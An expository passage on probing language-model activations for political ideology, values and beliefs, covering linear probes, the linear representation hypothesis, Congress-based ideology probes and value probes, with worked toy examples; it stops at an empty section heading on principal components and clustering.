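# Probing language model activations for a stable worldview: methods and known limitations

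## What it means to look for a worldview inside a language model

To probe a language model, a researcher feeds it text, records the numbers it computes while processing that text, and trains a second, much simpler model, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from those numbers alone. If the probe does well on text that wasn't in its training data, the numbers carried information about the property. Computational linguists first used probing to look for grammar. Researchers now also look for truth, emotions, political ideology and moral values, and some ask whether a language model contains anything like a worldview, meaning attitudes on many subjects that are related to one another, as a person's opinion on taxes gives some guide to their opinion on immigration. A model could have a worldview in several senses, and an experiment that supports one of them often doesn't test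 the others.

### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark) that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains the design with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers, and produces a distribution in which "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write a longer text, software picks a likely token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again.

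Each layer does two jobs. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the numbers at "in" can reflect the fact that "New" came before "Orleans". Several attention heads work side by side. Each head gives every token a set of weights over itself and the tokens before it, and adds to that token's list a mixture of what the weighted tokens hold. Then a small neural network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each token separately. Both parts add to what is already there and leave the rest in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, write the step at layer ℓ (leaving out some rescaling) as

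h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the vector once attention has made its addition. The running vector h is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. A model with 80 layers, given a text of 1,000 tokens, produces 80,000 activations in the residual stream alone, each of them typically thousands of numbers long, and anyone who probes it has to choose which ones to look at.

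A single number in an activation rarely stands for a single concept, so researchers look for a direction, which is a fixed vector in the same space. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. In a toy model whose activations have only two entries, the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, might stand for "favours higher taxes". A sentence with the activation (3, 1) then scores 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, and one with the activation (−2, 1) scores −1.2 + 0.8 = −0.4. A third sentence, at (−1, 4), also scores 2.6 although its activation is far from the first one, because the projection measures only how far an activation extends along v.

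The two standard interventions use the same arithmetic. Steering adds the direction while the model runs. Adding 2v to (−2, 1) gives (−0.8, 2.6), which raises the score from −0.4 to 1.6. Ablation removes the direction. Subtracting 2.6v from (3, 1) leaves (1.44, −1.08), which scores zero. A linear probe is a projection plus a constant, with weights learned from labelled examples while the model stays frozen.

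### Training and personas

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in an enormous number of documents, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely. Post-training then turns the model into a usable assistant. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), this usually involves fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification of how the model should behave.

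During pretraining, a language model learns to represent the authors and characters in text, because predicting what they will say next requires some model of who they are. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which David, who secretly wants the job that Linda is applying for, writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story well, a model must represent what David wants and what Linda does not know. On this account, pretraining teaches a large repertoire of such characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users then talk to.

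A persona is the character a model speaks as, by default the helpful assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines the term more exactly as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has one persona, as long as their values stay the same. The same paper warns that post-training may assemble the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, which could make its values a patchwork. If so, there is no particular reason to expect the Assistant's attitudes to be as consistent as one person's, and researchers have to check whether they are.

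### The linear representation hypothesis

Most probing assumes that concepts correspond to directions in a model's activation space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, projecting an activation onto the right direction measures how strongly a concept is present, and adding that direction to the activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly. The idea goes back to word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier systems learned for each word. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) describes the best-known example, in which subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the one for "Woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "Queen". The same step appears to lead from male to female anywhere in the space.

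The regularity was less consistent than the example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" still spread, from two new papers in 2022 to 447 in 2025 by the survey's count. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis without testing it.

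The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis says that networks represent every feature as a direction. This is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak form says only that networks represent some features as directions. This is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can say that any counterexample is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify a model, a place inside it, a feature and a dataset for each claim. The feature counts as linearly represented there if some linear map from the activations predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. The result can depend on how the researcher defines the feature. Probes on a network trained on the board game Othello distinguished black pieces from white with 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished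 "mine" from "yours" with 99% accuracy. Similarly, a probe for "left-wing" might fail while a probe for a related contrast succeeded.

Even then, "linear" can refer to several claims. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as lists of equal length. If we double the first entry of every activation in the toy model, (3, 1) becomes (6, 1). This only changes the units, and later layers could undo it. A probe's weights must then change from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.3, 0.8) to give the old score of 2.6, while a steering vector of (0.6, 0.8) must become (1.2, 0.8) to produce the equivalent shift. So a vector that reads a concept well is not necessarily the one that changes it, and success at one task is only indirect evidence about the other.

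Barez and colleagues consider the linear representation hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. The mathematical arguments for linearity cover only a model's last layer, but experiments, including one on liberal and conservative perspectives, tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. One proposed explanation for why linear directions form is that relations become linear if they appear often in training text, as country and capital do, but not if they are rare, like company and chief executive. If that is right, we should expect a model trained on a lot of political writing to have a left–right direction, whether or not the model itself has a political leaning.

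### From grammar to outlooks

The word "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied networks that classify images. Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear classifier on the activations at each layer, without changing the network, and compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points. In one well-known network, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

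The later layers in that result made information about the picture easier for a linear classifier to use. They could not add information that was missing from the pixels, so the early layers contained everything the late ones did. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference by printing the raw bytes of a photograph of a lion beside the photograph itself. The bytes hold at least as much information, but a person can recognise the lion only in the photograph. A linear probe therefore measures how accessible information is, and information can become more accessible without any training. On a simple digit-recognition task, the layers of an untrained network cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

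Work on language had started slightly earlier. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict properties of grammar and meaning. Dozens of later studies examined parts of speech, tense and sentence structure to find out what networks had learned that nobody had explicitly built into them.

Researchers have a more practical reason to study outlooks. They have long given models political questionnaires, but the answers show what a model outputs under one prompt, not what produced that output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates, recommends some of them and gives its reasons. Those reasons might be sound even if the model based its recommendations on race or gender. If researchers could read the relevant internal states directly, they could compare them with the stated reasons.

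### Four claims that often run together

Someone who says that a model "has" a political outlook is usually making four claims at once: that political leaning can be decoded from the model's activations, that the model organises many political concepts in a meaningful geometry, that this organisation is stable, and that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues draw a simpler distinction between forming a representation and using it.

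To check for decodability, the researcher could collect passages about taxation, half by left-wing and half by right-wing authors, train a linear probe on the activations at one layer, and test it on passages by authors whose work was not used to train it. High accuracy would show that the leaning of a passage about tax is decodable at that layer, but little more. Phrases like "tax the rich" and "tax relief" reveal an author's leaning, so a program that only counted words might be just as accurate.

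Geometric analysis examines how concepts relate to each other. The researcher fits a separate direction for each of a dozen issues, such as taxation, immigration, policing and abortion, and measures the angles between them. If the model had a worldview structure, positions that go together in people's politics should lie along similar directions, and the exceptions should match human ones, such as libertarians siding with the right on taxes but not on drugs. The pattern must also be stronger than chance would produce. Even random directions are nearly perpendicular in thousands of dimensions, so a right angle between two directions is not evidence that the model represents the two concepts separately.

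To test stability, the researcher applies the same directions, without refitting them, to other topics, to paraphrases, to a model playing a character such as a retired general, and to later points in a conversation, such as the fortieth turn. A high score should mean the same thing in each case, but it may not. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a direction separating factual from non-factual answers could reverse within a few turns on the topic under discussion.

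Testing whether the model uses the direction requires intervention. The researcher steers the model along the direction while it answers policy questions, and checks whether the answers move left or right as predicted. Ablating the direction should weaken any lean in the answers. Steering along or ablating a random direction of the same length should have neither effect.

Some of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a model might rely on a direction for taxation that is unrelated to its directions for anything else, in which case it would be using the direction without having a worldview. Or it might contain a well-organized, stable map of human politics and rely on it heavily, but only to predict what politicians and newspaper columnists will say next. All four claims would then be true, but it would still be unclear whether the researcher had found the model's own politics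 or those of the people it predicts.

### Whose worldview?

A finding about worldview may concern the views expressed in a text, the views of a character the model is playing, or the model's own outlook. When a model summarises a socialist manifesto, an activation that a probe places far to the left may reflect only the manifesto's views. An activation far to the right may likewise reflect the character's views if a user has asked the model to speak as a conservative senator. The model's own outlook would have to be a leaning that persists when researchers vary the documents and the characters independently.

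Some experimental evidence already supports distinguishing a character's views from the model's. A model told to play Aristotle will produce the claim that the Sun goes round the Earth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found that such prompting changed models' outputs but had little effect on truth-probe readings of their activations, although some kinds of fine-tuning changed both.

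It is hard to say what counts as the model's own worldview, because the default Assistant is also a persona. Marks and colleagues describe two extreme views. In one, the network has its own aims and the Assistant is a mask. In the other, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and only the simulated Assistant has anything like aims. They leave the question open. If the second view is right, the model's own worldview is just that of the persona it simulates most often.

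Philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask which entity, if any, would be a mind. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, see three serious candidates: a single running instance of the model, a persona within such an instance, and the model insofar as it carries a given persona. The choice affects measurement. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, let models reason for a while, split the run into branches, and questioned each branch independently. The models' apparent beliefs shifted meaningfully as they reasoned, so a reading from one instance may not hold for the model in general.

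### When an internal state counts as a belief

A worldview includes values as well as beliefs, but philosophers have worked out more explicit tests for beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein note that the standard ways of measuring human belief, such as offering bets, make little sense for a system that cannot collect winnings. But researchers can see every number inside the model, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false (or as more or less probable) and that the model uses when it produces output. They propose four conditions, which such a tag can meet to varying degrees.

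Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on matters where one would expect the model to know the answer, since one reason to attribute beliefs to a model is to explain why it performs well. But on any usable test set, other properties coincide with truth, such as "believed by most Westerners", and a probe may be tracking one of those instead. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier shown that one published probe fell from over 80% accuracy to 40–60% when they added sentences containing "not".

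Coherence requires the readings to roughly obey logic or the laws of probability, stay the same under paraphrase, and extend to compound sentences. A method that works for "Paris is in France" should also work for that sentence joined to another by "and". A researcher can test coherence without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer will not rate both "even" and "odd" as very likely. Coherence alone is too weak a test, because a method could be tracking what most Westerners believe, which is also fairly coherent.

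Uniformity requires one decoding scheme to work across subjects, such as cities and arithmetic. A direction that meant "true" on one topic and "false" on another would fail this condition. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that the condition is pragmatic, because a model could track truth differently for each subject. Such a model would have beliefs of a sort, but no single internal representation of belief that researchers could read.

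The use criterion requires the model to rely on the state in a role that suits a belief. For example, suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. If a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. Beliefs are harder to test in this way than grammar. If a researcher edits the representation of "People" from plural to singular, they know in advance that the next word should change from "are" to "is". The effect of editing a belief depends on what else the system is doing, because an honest adviser and a deceptive one both benefit from true beliefs but act differently on them.

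They leave open whether beliefs must also persist over time. That may be reasonable for a single belief, but it is harder to accept for a worldview, because an outlook that disappeared after ten turns of conversation would hardly count as one.

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs predicts its actions well enough, so on their view there is no need to search inside the model. Smolin and Wilder tested this using only behaviour. They asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases per domain, such as whether a given patient should be screened for kidney disease. They then tested whether a single hidden number per case, read as a degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, this number ranked outcomes correctly about 80–95% of the time; for weaker models it did much worse.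 Herrmann and Levinstein had doubted in 2024 that behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs in language models. These results suggest that this doubt was too strong, at least for well-defined yes-or-no questions, but they do not show where in the activations the beliefs are represented, if anywhere.

Accuracy is the hardest condition to meet for politics and morals because it requires settled facts. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" and "humans have free will" from their test sets for this reason. A worldview consists largely of such claims, so a researcher who probes for one can't label them by fact and must instead take labels from an author's party, a questionnaire, or another model's ratings.

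## Building a linear probe from labelled examples

The choice of labels largely determines what a probe will measure. The rest of the procedure is fairly mechanical. The researcher writes prompts, chooses which activations to record, fits the probe on some of the examples and scores it on the rest. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, did this for the American left–right scale, and several later studies copy their design.

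### Labels, prompts and activations

Kim and colleagues took their labels from DW-NOMINATE, a standard method in political science that uses roll-call votes to place each member of the US Congress on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Members who usually vote together get similar scores. Kim and colleagues used the scores of 552 people from the 116th Congress (2019–2021), including non-voting delegates, members who took over a seat mid-term, and the president.

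The dataset has one prompt per politician. In each prompt, a user asks for a statement by the named politician, and the model's reply already begins with the year 2019, the name and the words "said that". The model has not yet generated any of the statement itself. Only the name changes between prompts, which keeps topic and wording constant but also means that whatever the probe finds must come from what the model associates with the name.

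Researchers most often record activations at the prompt's last token, because attention can collect information there from all the earlier tokens. The best layer is hard to guess in advance, so they usually fit a separate probe at each layer and compare them. Kim and colleagues probed individual attention heads rather than the residual stream, recording each head's output before the layer adds it to the stream. Their three models, Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b, each have 32 layers of 32 heads. This gives 1,024 probes per model, each taking 128 numbers as input.

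### Splitting the data

A probe's score is only meaningful on examples that were not used to fit it. Kim and colleagues randomly split the lawmakers into two halves, fitted the probes on one half and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the two results. This is called two-fold cross-validation. There was only one prompt per lawmaker, so no lawmaker could be in both halves.

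A random split gives misleading test scores when there are several texts per person. With 200 tweets from each of 500 politicians, an even random split puts about 100 of each politician's tweets in the training set and 100 in the test set. The probe can then learn to recognise a senator by her home state or favourite hashtags, and label her test tweets with the party it learned for her in training. It could score well even if the activations contained nothing about politics in general. Keeping all of a politician's tweets in the same set removes this shortcut. It also gives a more realistic idea of the sample size, since the 100,000 tweets contain only 500 independent labels.

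Topics can cause a similar problem. If the left-wing examples are mostly about healthcare and the right-wing ones mostly about border security, a probe that detects topic will seem to detect political leaning. Testing the probe on topics excluded from its training data exposes this, as long as each topic has examples from both sides. In machine-written datasets, statements generated from the same headline also need to be held out together, because they are closely related.

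Choosing a layer or head also uses up data. Someone who fits 1,024 probes and reports the one with the best test score has selected partly for luck. The clean solution is to make such choices on a third set of examples and use the test set only once, at the end.

### Fitting the direction

Let x_i be the activation for example i, y_i its label, w the probe's weights and b its constant. The probe predicts w·x_i + b, where the dot is the dot product.

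For labels on a continuous scale, such as DW-NOMINATE scores, researchers usually use ridge regression. It chooses w and b to minimise

Σ_i (y_i − w·x_i − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The first part is the squared error over the training examples. The second is a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, which discourages large weights. If the activations and labels both average zero, the solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

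where each row of X is one activation, y is the list of labels and I is the identity matrix. Suppose that activations are single numbers and there are two examples, with activations 1 and −1 and labels 0.5 and −0.5. Then w = 1/(2 + λ), which is 0.5 without a penalty and 0.25 with λ = 2.

The penalty matters because a regression without one can generally fit any labels perfectly, including random ones, when each activation has 4,096 numbers and there are only 276 training lawmakers. Overfitting is less of a risk with a single head, which has only 128 numbers. The rank correlation of the best Llama-2 head was 0.818 without a penalty, 0.854 with λ = 1 and 0.843 with λ = 1,000.

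For labels with two values, such as left (0) and right (1), the usual method is logistic regression. It turns the probe's score into a probability,

p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x_i + b)))

and chooses w and b to minimise

−Σ_i [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)]

usually with the same kind of penalty. A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%. Confident mistakes are the most expensive.

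The simplest method is to subtract the average activation of one class from that of the other:

d = mean(x for right-wing examples) − mean(x for left-wing examples)

Using the difference between the class averages, d, as the probe's direction requires no search for the best weights, but it ignores how the activations vary within each class. Suppose the second entry of a two-entry activation measures how formal a passage is, while the first mixes formality with political leaning. A formal and a casual right-wing passage have the activations (4, 3) and (−2, −3), and their left-wing counterparts have (2, 3) and (−4, −3). The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so d = (2, 0). Projecting onto d uses only the first entry, so the formal left-wing passage scores as more right-wing than the casual right-wing one. The direction (1, −1) subtracts the formality and gives both right-wing passages a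 score of 1 and both left-wing passages a score of −1. Regression can find that direction because it accounts for how the two entries vary together.

### Scoring the probe

Accuracy, the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly, depends on where the researcher puts the cut-off between left and right. The AUC, or area under the curve, doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right-wing example scores higher than a randomly chosen left-wing one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the toy example, the difference of means orders three of the four right–left pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.75, and the direction (1, −1) orders all four correctly, for an AUC of 1. In *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), a logistic-regression probe that predicted the party of members of Congress from their tweets had an AUC of 0.945, or 0.935 under cross-validation.

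For continuous labels, Kim and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the predictions with the order of the true scores. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd_i² / (n(n² − 1))

where d_i is the difference between example i's two ranks and n is the number of examples. If a probe ranks five lawmakers correctly except for swapping the first two, then Σd_i² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Random ordering gives about 0 on average, and a perfectly reversed order gives −1.

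AUC and rank correlation don't measure whether a score of zero means "centrist". Kim and colleagues had their models write essays on nine divisive issues without asking them to take a side. The average probe score was slightly right of zero for all three models, at 0.143 for Mistral and about 0.05 for the other two. But when the same models wrote short statements on the same issues, GPT-4o rated them as leaning liberal on average. A small positive score is therefore poor evidence that a text is slightly conservative.

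### Results for the US Congress

The table gives the rank correlations that Kim and colleagues report. Probes on many heads in the middle layers, roughly the 10th to the 20th, ranked unseen lawmakers with a correlation of around 0.8.

| | Llama-2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Average of the 32 best heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Best non-linear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
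| Labels cubed | 0.842 | 0.841 | 0.860 |
| Labels replaced by sin(10y) | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.558 |
| Labels shuffled | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| News outlets, without refitting | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |

The information was spread across many heads. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads helped only a little, and averaging 512 heads, half of the total, still gave 0.848 in Llama-2. Small neural networks with one hidden layer, which can fit curved patterns, did slightly better than linear probes in Vicuna and slightly worse in Mistral.

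Shuffling the scores among the lawmakers removes any real connection between names and labels, but the best head still reached a correlation of about 0.15. This is roughly the highest correlation that 1,024 uninformative probes should produce by chance with 276 lawmakers in each test half, so selecting the best head explains at most a small part of the correlation reported with the real scores.

The cubed and sine-transformed labels were meant to test whether a linear probe could fit any systematic pattern. Cubing keeps the lawmakers in the same order but squeezes moderates towards zero. As expected, the rank correlation barely changed, but R², the share of the variation in the labels that the probe accounts for, fell from 0.82 to 0.61 in Llama-2. The function sin(10y) rises and falls about three times between −1 and 1, which scrambles the order. With those labels, the rank correlation fell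 to about 0.55 and Llama-2's R² to 0.30. The activations appear to follow the original scale better than the distorted versions.

### Ideology, party or reputation

These checks can't distinguish ideology from party membership, because the two parties barely overlap on the DW-NOMINATE scale in recent Congresses. Zhang (2026) acknowledges that the scores correlate strongly with party in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a thesis that applies the same method to newer models.

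A probe that carried only party information would behave in much the same way under both transformations. Take two Democrats at −0.6 and −0.2 and two Republicans at 0.2 and 0.6. Predicting the party average for each of them accounts for 80% of the variation in their scores but only 54% in the cubed scores, because cubing exaggerates the differences within each party. The sine labels also retain some party information. A Democrat at −0.4 gets the label sin(−4) = 0.76 and a Republican at 0.5 gets sin(5) = −0.96, so fairly typical members of the two parties still have labels of opposite sign. This may be why the correlation with the sine labels stayed well above the shuffled baseline.

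The headline correlation is more informative. Suppose that the parties are equal in size and don't overlap, and that a probe separates them perfectly but puts the members of each party in random order. Its rank correlation will be about 0.75. If its ordering within each party has a rank correlation of r with the true one, the overall figure becomes

ρ = 0.75 + 0.25r

The best Llama-2 head reached 0.854, which corresponds to a within-party r of about 0.42 if the head separated the parties perfectly. So the probe probably carries some information about who is more conservative than their party colleagues, but it orders people within each party much less accurately than 0.854 suggests.

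It would be better to measure the correlation separately among Democrats and among Republicans. *Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026), which replicates the work and extends it to Europe, lists party-controlled analysis among the tests still needed. The closest existing evidence comes from model outputs rather than activations. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023) derived ideology scores for senators from ChatGPT's answers. These scores matched people's perceptions of the senators' ideology better than DW-NOMINATE did, both overall and within each party. Language models can evidently have information about ideological differences within a party, but this doesn't show that a linear probe trained on all lawmakers together picks it up.

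Nourji also measured how much of the signal comes from names alone. In one control, the model had to reverse the characters in a politician's name, a task unrelated to politics. New probes trained on these activations still reached 0.771 in Llama-2, 0.682 in Llama-3.1 and 0.692 in Qwen-2.5, compared with 0.854, 0.881 and 0.833 for the political prompt. A large part of the signal is therefore present whenever a well-known name appears in the prompt, whatever the task. The control figures are close to the 0.75 that party alone could produce, so the model may retrieve the politician's party from the name and add finer detail only when it has to produce a political statement. Even an unfamiliar name may help somewhat, because most women in the 116th Congress were Democrats and first names usually reveal gender. Running the fitted probe on invented names would show how much such names help.

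The models might also have memorised DW-NOMINATE scores, which are freely available online. Kim and colleagues addressed this by testing the probes on news outlets, which don't cast votes or belong to parties. They prompted the models to write as each of 400 American outlets and applied the 32 best Congress probes without refitting them. They compared the probes' predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, whose panels of one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst rate articles. The correlation was 0.798 for Llama-2 (an appendix gives 0.765) and somewhat lower for the other two models. Steering the models along the probes' directions while they wrote about policy also tended to move the text left or right as intended. Neither result should have occurred if the directions encoded only memorised scores.

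Reputation could still explain the result for news outlets, because a model's training text often describes Fox News as conservative, just as it does Rand Paul. It could also explain Zhang's finding that a direction fitted on names works on pictures. In a model that handles both images and text, the readings for 550 official portraits of members of Congress correlated at 0.54 with the members' DW-NOMINATE scores, but Zhang notes that the model may have recognised some of the faces.

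The safest description is that the Congress probe measures the left–right reputation of whoever the model is about to imitate. A model could represent that reputation accurately regardless of its own political leanings, if it has any.

### Outside the United States

If the probe depends on reputation, it should do worse on people and parties that English-language text rarely discusses. Kim and colleagues applied the Llama-2 Congress probes to 411 parties from other countries, using labels from the Manifesto Project, which places parties on a left–right scale. The overall correlation was only 0.531. It was 0.920 in New Zealand, 0.916 in Australia, 0.883 in Canada and 0.845 in the United Kingdom, but weak or negative in some other countries. Each country has few parties, so the individual figures are rough. But the four strong results they highlight all come from English-speaking countries,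 as we would expect if the probe depends on reputation.

The model might know less about politics elsewhere, or "left" and "right" might mean something different there. To test whether the information was present at all, Nourji trained new probes on 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004. The labels came from roll-call votes, by a method closely related to DW-NOMINATE. The best heads reached 0.415 in Llama-2, 0.458 in Qwen-2.5 and 0.667 in Llama-3.1. Probes for American Congresses of the same period reached 0.80–0.87, so the age of the data is not the main problem. Nourji suggests that the models saw less text about the European politicians, much of it in other languages, and that the European scale may not match the American one.

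The heads that worked best for Congress also tended to work best for the European Parliament. Across all heads, Nourji found a rank correlation of 0.85–0.92 between the two sets of scores, compared with 0.48–0.62 between either set and the name-reversal control. This suggests that the models process American and European politics in similar heads, but not necessarily along the same directions, because two probes on one head can have perpendicular weights. Applying the American probes to the European politicians without refitting would show whether the directions are shared.

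### Four political dimensions instead of one

France's National Front, usually described as far right, has supported left-leaning economic policies. A single left–right label hides such combinations. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, therefore replaced it with four, based on an online political quiz called 8values:

| Dimension | Left | Right |
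|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Markets |
| Diplomatic | Global cooperation | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Social | Progress | Tradition |

GPT-4o generated about 10,000 left- and right-leaning statements about 970 headlines from AllSides, a website that tracks media bias. Because each headline has statements from both sides, the news topic alone does not reveal the label.

Hu and colleagues compared three ways of finding a direction in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on held-out statements for three of the models, averaged over the four dimensions, with the best layer chosen for each. The third method takes the direction along which the differences between paired left and right statements vary most.

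| | Llama3-1B | Llama3-8B | Gemma-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 93% | 96% | 92% |
| Difference of means | 75% | 92% | 64% |
| Main direction of variation | 53% | 84% | 50% |

Logistic regression scored above 90% in all eight models. A probe may fail because of the fitting method, and a researcher who tried only the third method on Gemma-1B would have concluded that the model did not represent political leaning at all.

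Logistic regression was least accurate on the civil dimension, at 85–92%, compared with 96–99% on the diplomatic one. The labels may be part of the reason, because they treat liberty as left-wing, but the civil topics include guns, where American conservatives usually argue for liberty and liberals for regulation. A probe trained on party labels and one trained on these labels could classify the same sentence differently even if both were well fitted.

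The labels record which instructions GPT-4o received when it was told to pretend to be an assistant with a given leaning who supported a particular idea, such as border control or wealth redistribution. A probe might therefore succeed by detecting the vocabulary that GPT-4o uses for each idea. To test this, Hu and colleagues ran the probes on statements from the 8values quiz and from an AllSides bias test. In Llama3-8B, the four specialised probes stayed accurate, while a probe trained on a single left–right axis got worse. This is good evidence that the specialised probes can handle new wording. However, the definitions of the four dimensions also came from the 8values quiz, so the test doesn't show that the probes would work with a different definition of left and right.

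### Probes for human values

There are no voting records for values such as courage or curiosity. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to produce both the texts and the labels for ten values: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones. A language model then explained each sentence in up to 80 words, and GPT-4o scored every word of the explanation from 0 to 6 for how strongly it brought the value to mind.

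The probes predicted these scores token by token in six models. They used a linear score with negative values set to zero,

prediction = max(0, w·x + b)

and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to almost zero. In most models the best layers were near the middle, such as layer 25 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, but in Gemma2-9B the best was layer 8 of 42.

A courage probe that scores texts about courage highly might be responding to any earnest discussion of virtue. To rule this out, BACH-V ran all ten probes on texts about all ten values and compared the average scores. Matched pairs, such as the courage probe on courage texts, scored higher than mismatched pairs in all six models. The same was true when BACH-V applied the probes, which were trained only on abstract explanations, to stories about concrete events and to the models' own reasoning about decisions. Three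 newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also rated the stories, and their ratings largely agreed with the probes' scores.

The grid is strong evidence that the probes distinguish the values from one another, but weaker evidence that they detect anything more abstract than words. GPT-4o had to use the name of the value in every relevant training sentence, so a detector for the word "courage" and closely related words would have done well. The stories are a better test because they can illustrate a value without naming it, but some of those printed in the paper do name it. One describes a scientist whose work was sustained "not by courage" but by ego, and another a power grid that is under stress and not "at rest". The comparison would be more convincing if it were repeated without any story that contains the value's name.

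The train-test split is also fairly lenient. For each value, the first 90% of the texts were used for training and the last 10% for testing. The underlying sentences all came from the same two prompts, each run 40 times, so the test texts probably resemble the training texts closely. The same 10% was also used to select the layer. The stories, some of which came from Wikipedia, news articles and a question-and-answer site, don't have this problem.

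Even a perfect BACH-V probe would measure how relevant a value is to a text, not whether anyone endorses it. An essay attacking patriotism should score as high as one praising it, because both bring patriotism to mind equally. To find a direction for endorsement, a researcher would need texts that discuss patriotism equally often but differ on whether it is good, much as Hu and colleagues' paired statements express opposing views of the same headline.

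## Mapping many concepts at once with principal components and clustering

The ten value probes described above could distinguish the values from one another, but a worldview depends on how concepts relate, and there may be hundreds of concepts. To study these relations, researchers usually compute one vector per concept and examine the vectors' relative positions.

### One vector per concept

The method extends the difference of means from two classes to many. The researcher collects texts about each concept, averages the model's activations over them, and subtracts the average over all the concepts:

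v_c = μ_c − (1/n) Σ_k μ_k

Here μ_c is the average activation for concept c, and n is the number of concepts. In a toy model whose activations have two entries, four emotions might come out like this:

| | Average activation | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Elated | (13, 6) | (3, 1) |
| Serene | (13, 4) | (3, −1) |
| Enraged | (7, 6) | (−3, 1) |
| Gloomy | (7, 4) | (−3, −1) |

The overall average is (10, 5). Cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Before the subtraction, elated and gloomy have a cosine similarity of 0.996, because a large component common to all the texts (they might all be short English stories, for instance) dominates both averages. After the subtraction, it is −1.

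The subtraction also makes every vector depend on which concepts are in the list. Enraged and gloomy have a cosine of 0.8 in the table, since both are unpleasant. If the list contained only those two, the overall average would be (7, 5), the vectors would be (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the cosine would be −1. Similarly, a researcher who mapped only conservative positions would find some of them pointing in opposite directions.

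### Components and clusters

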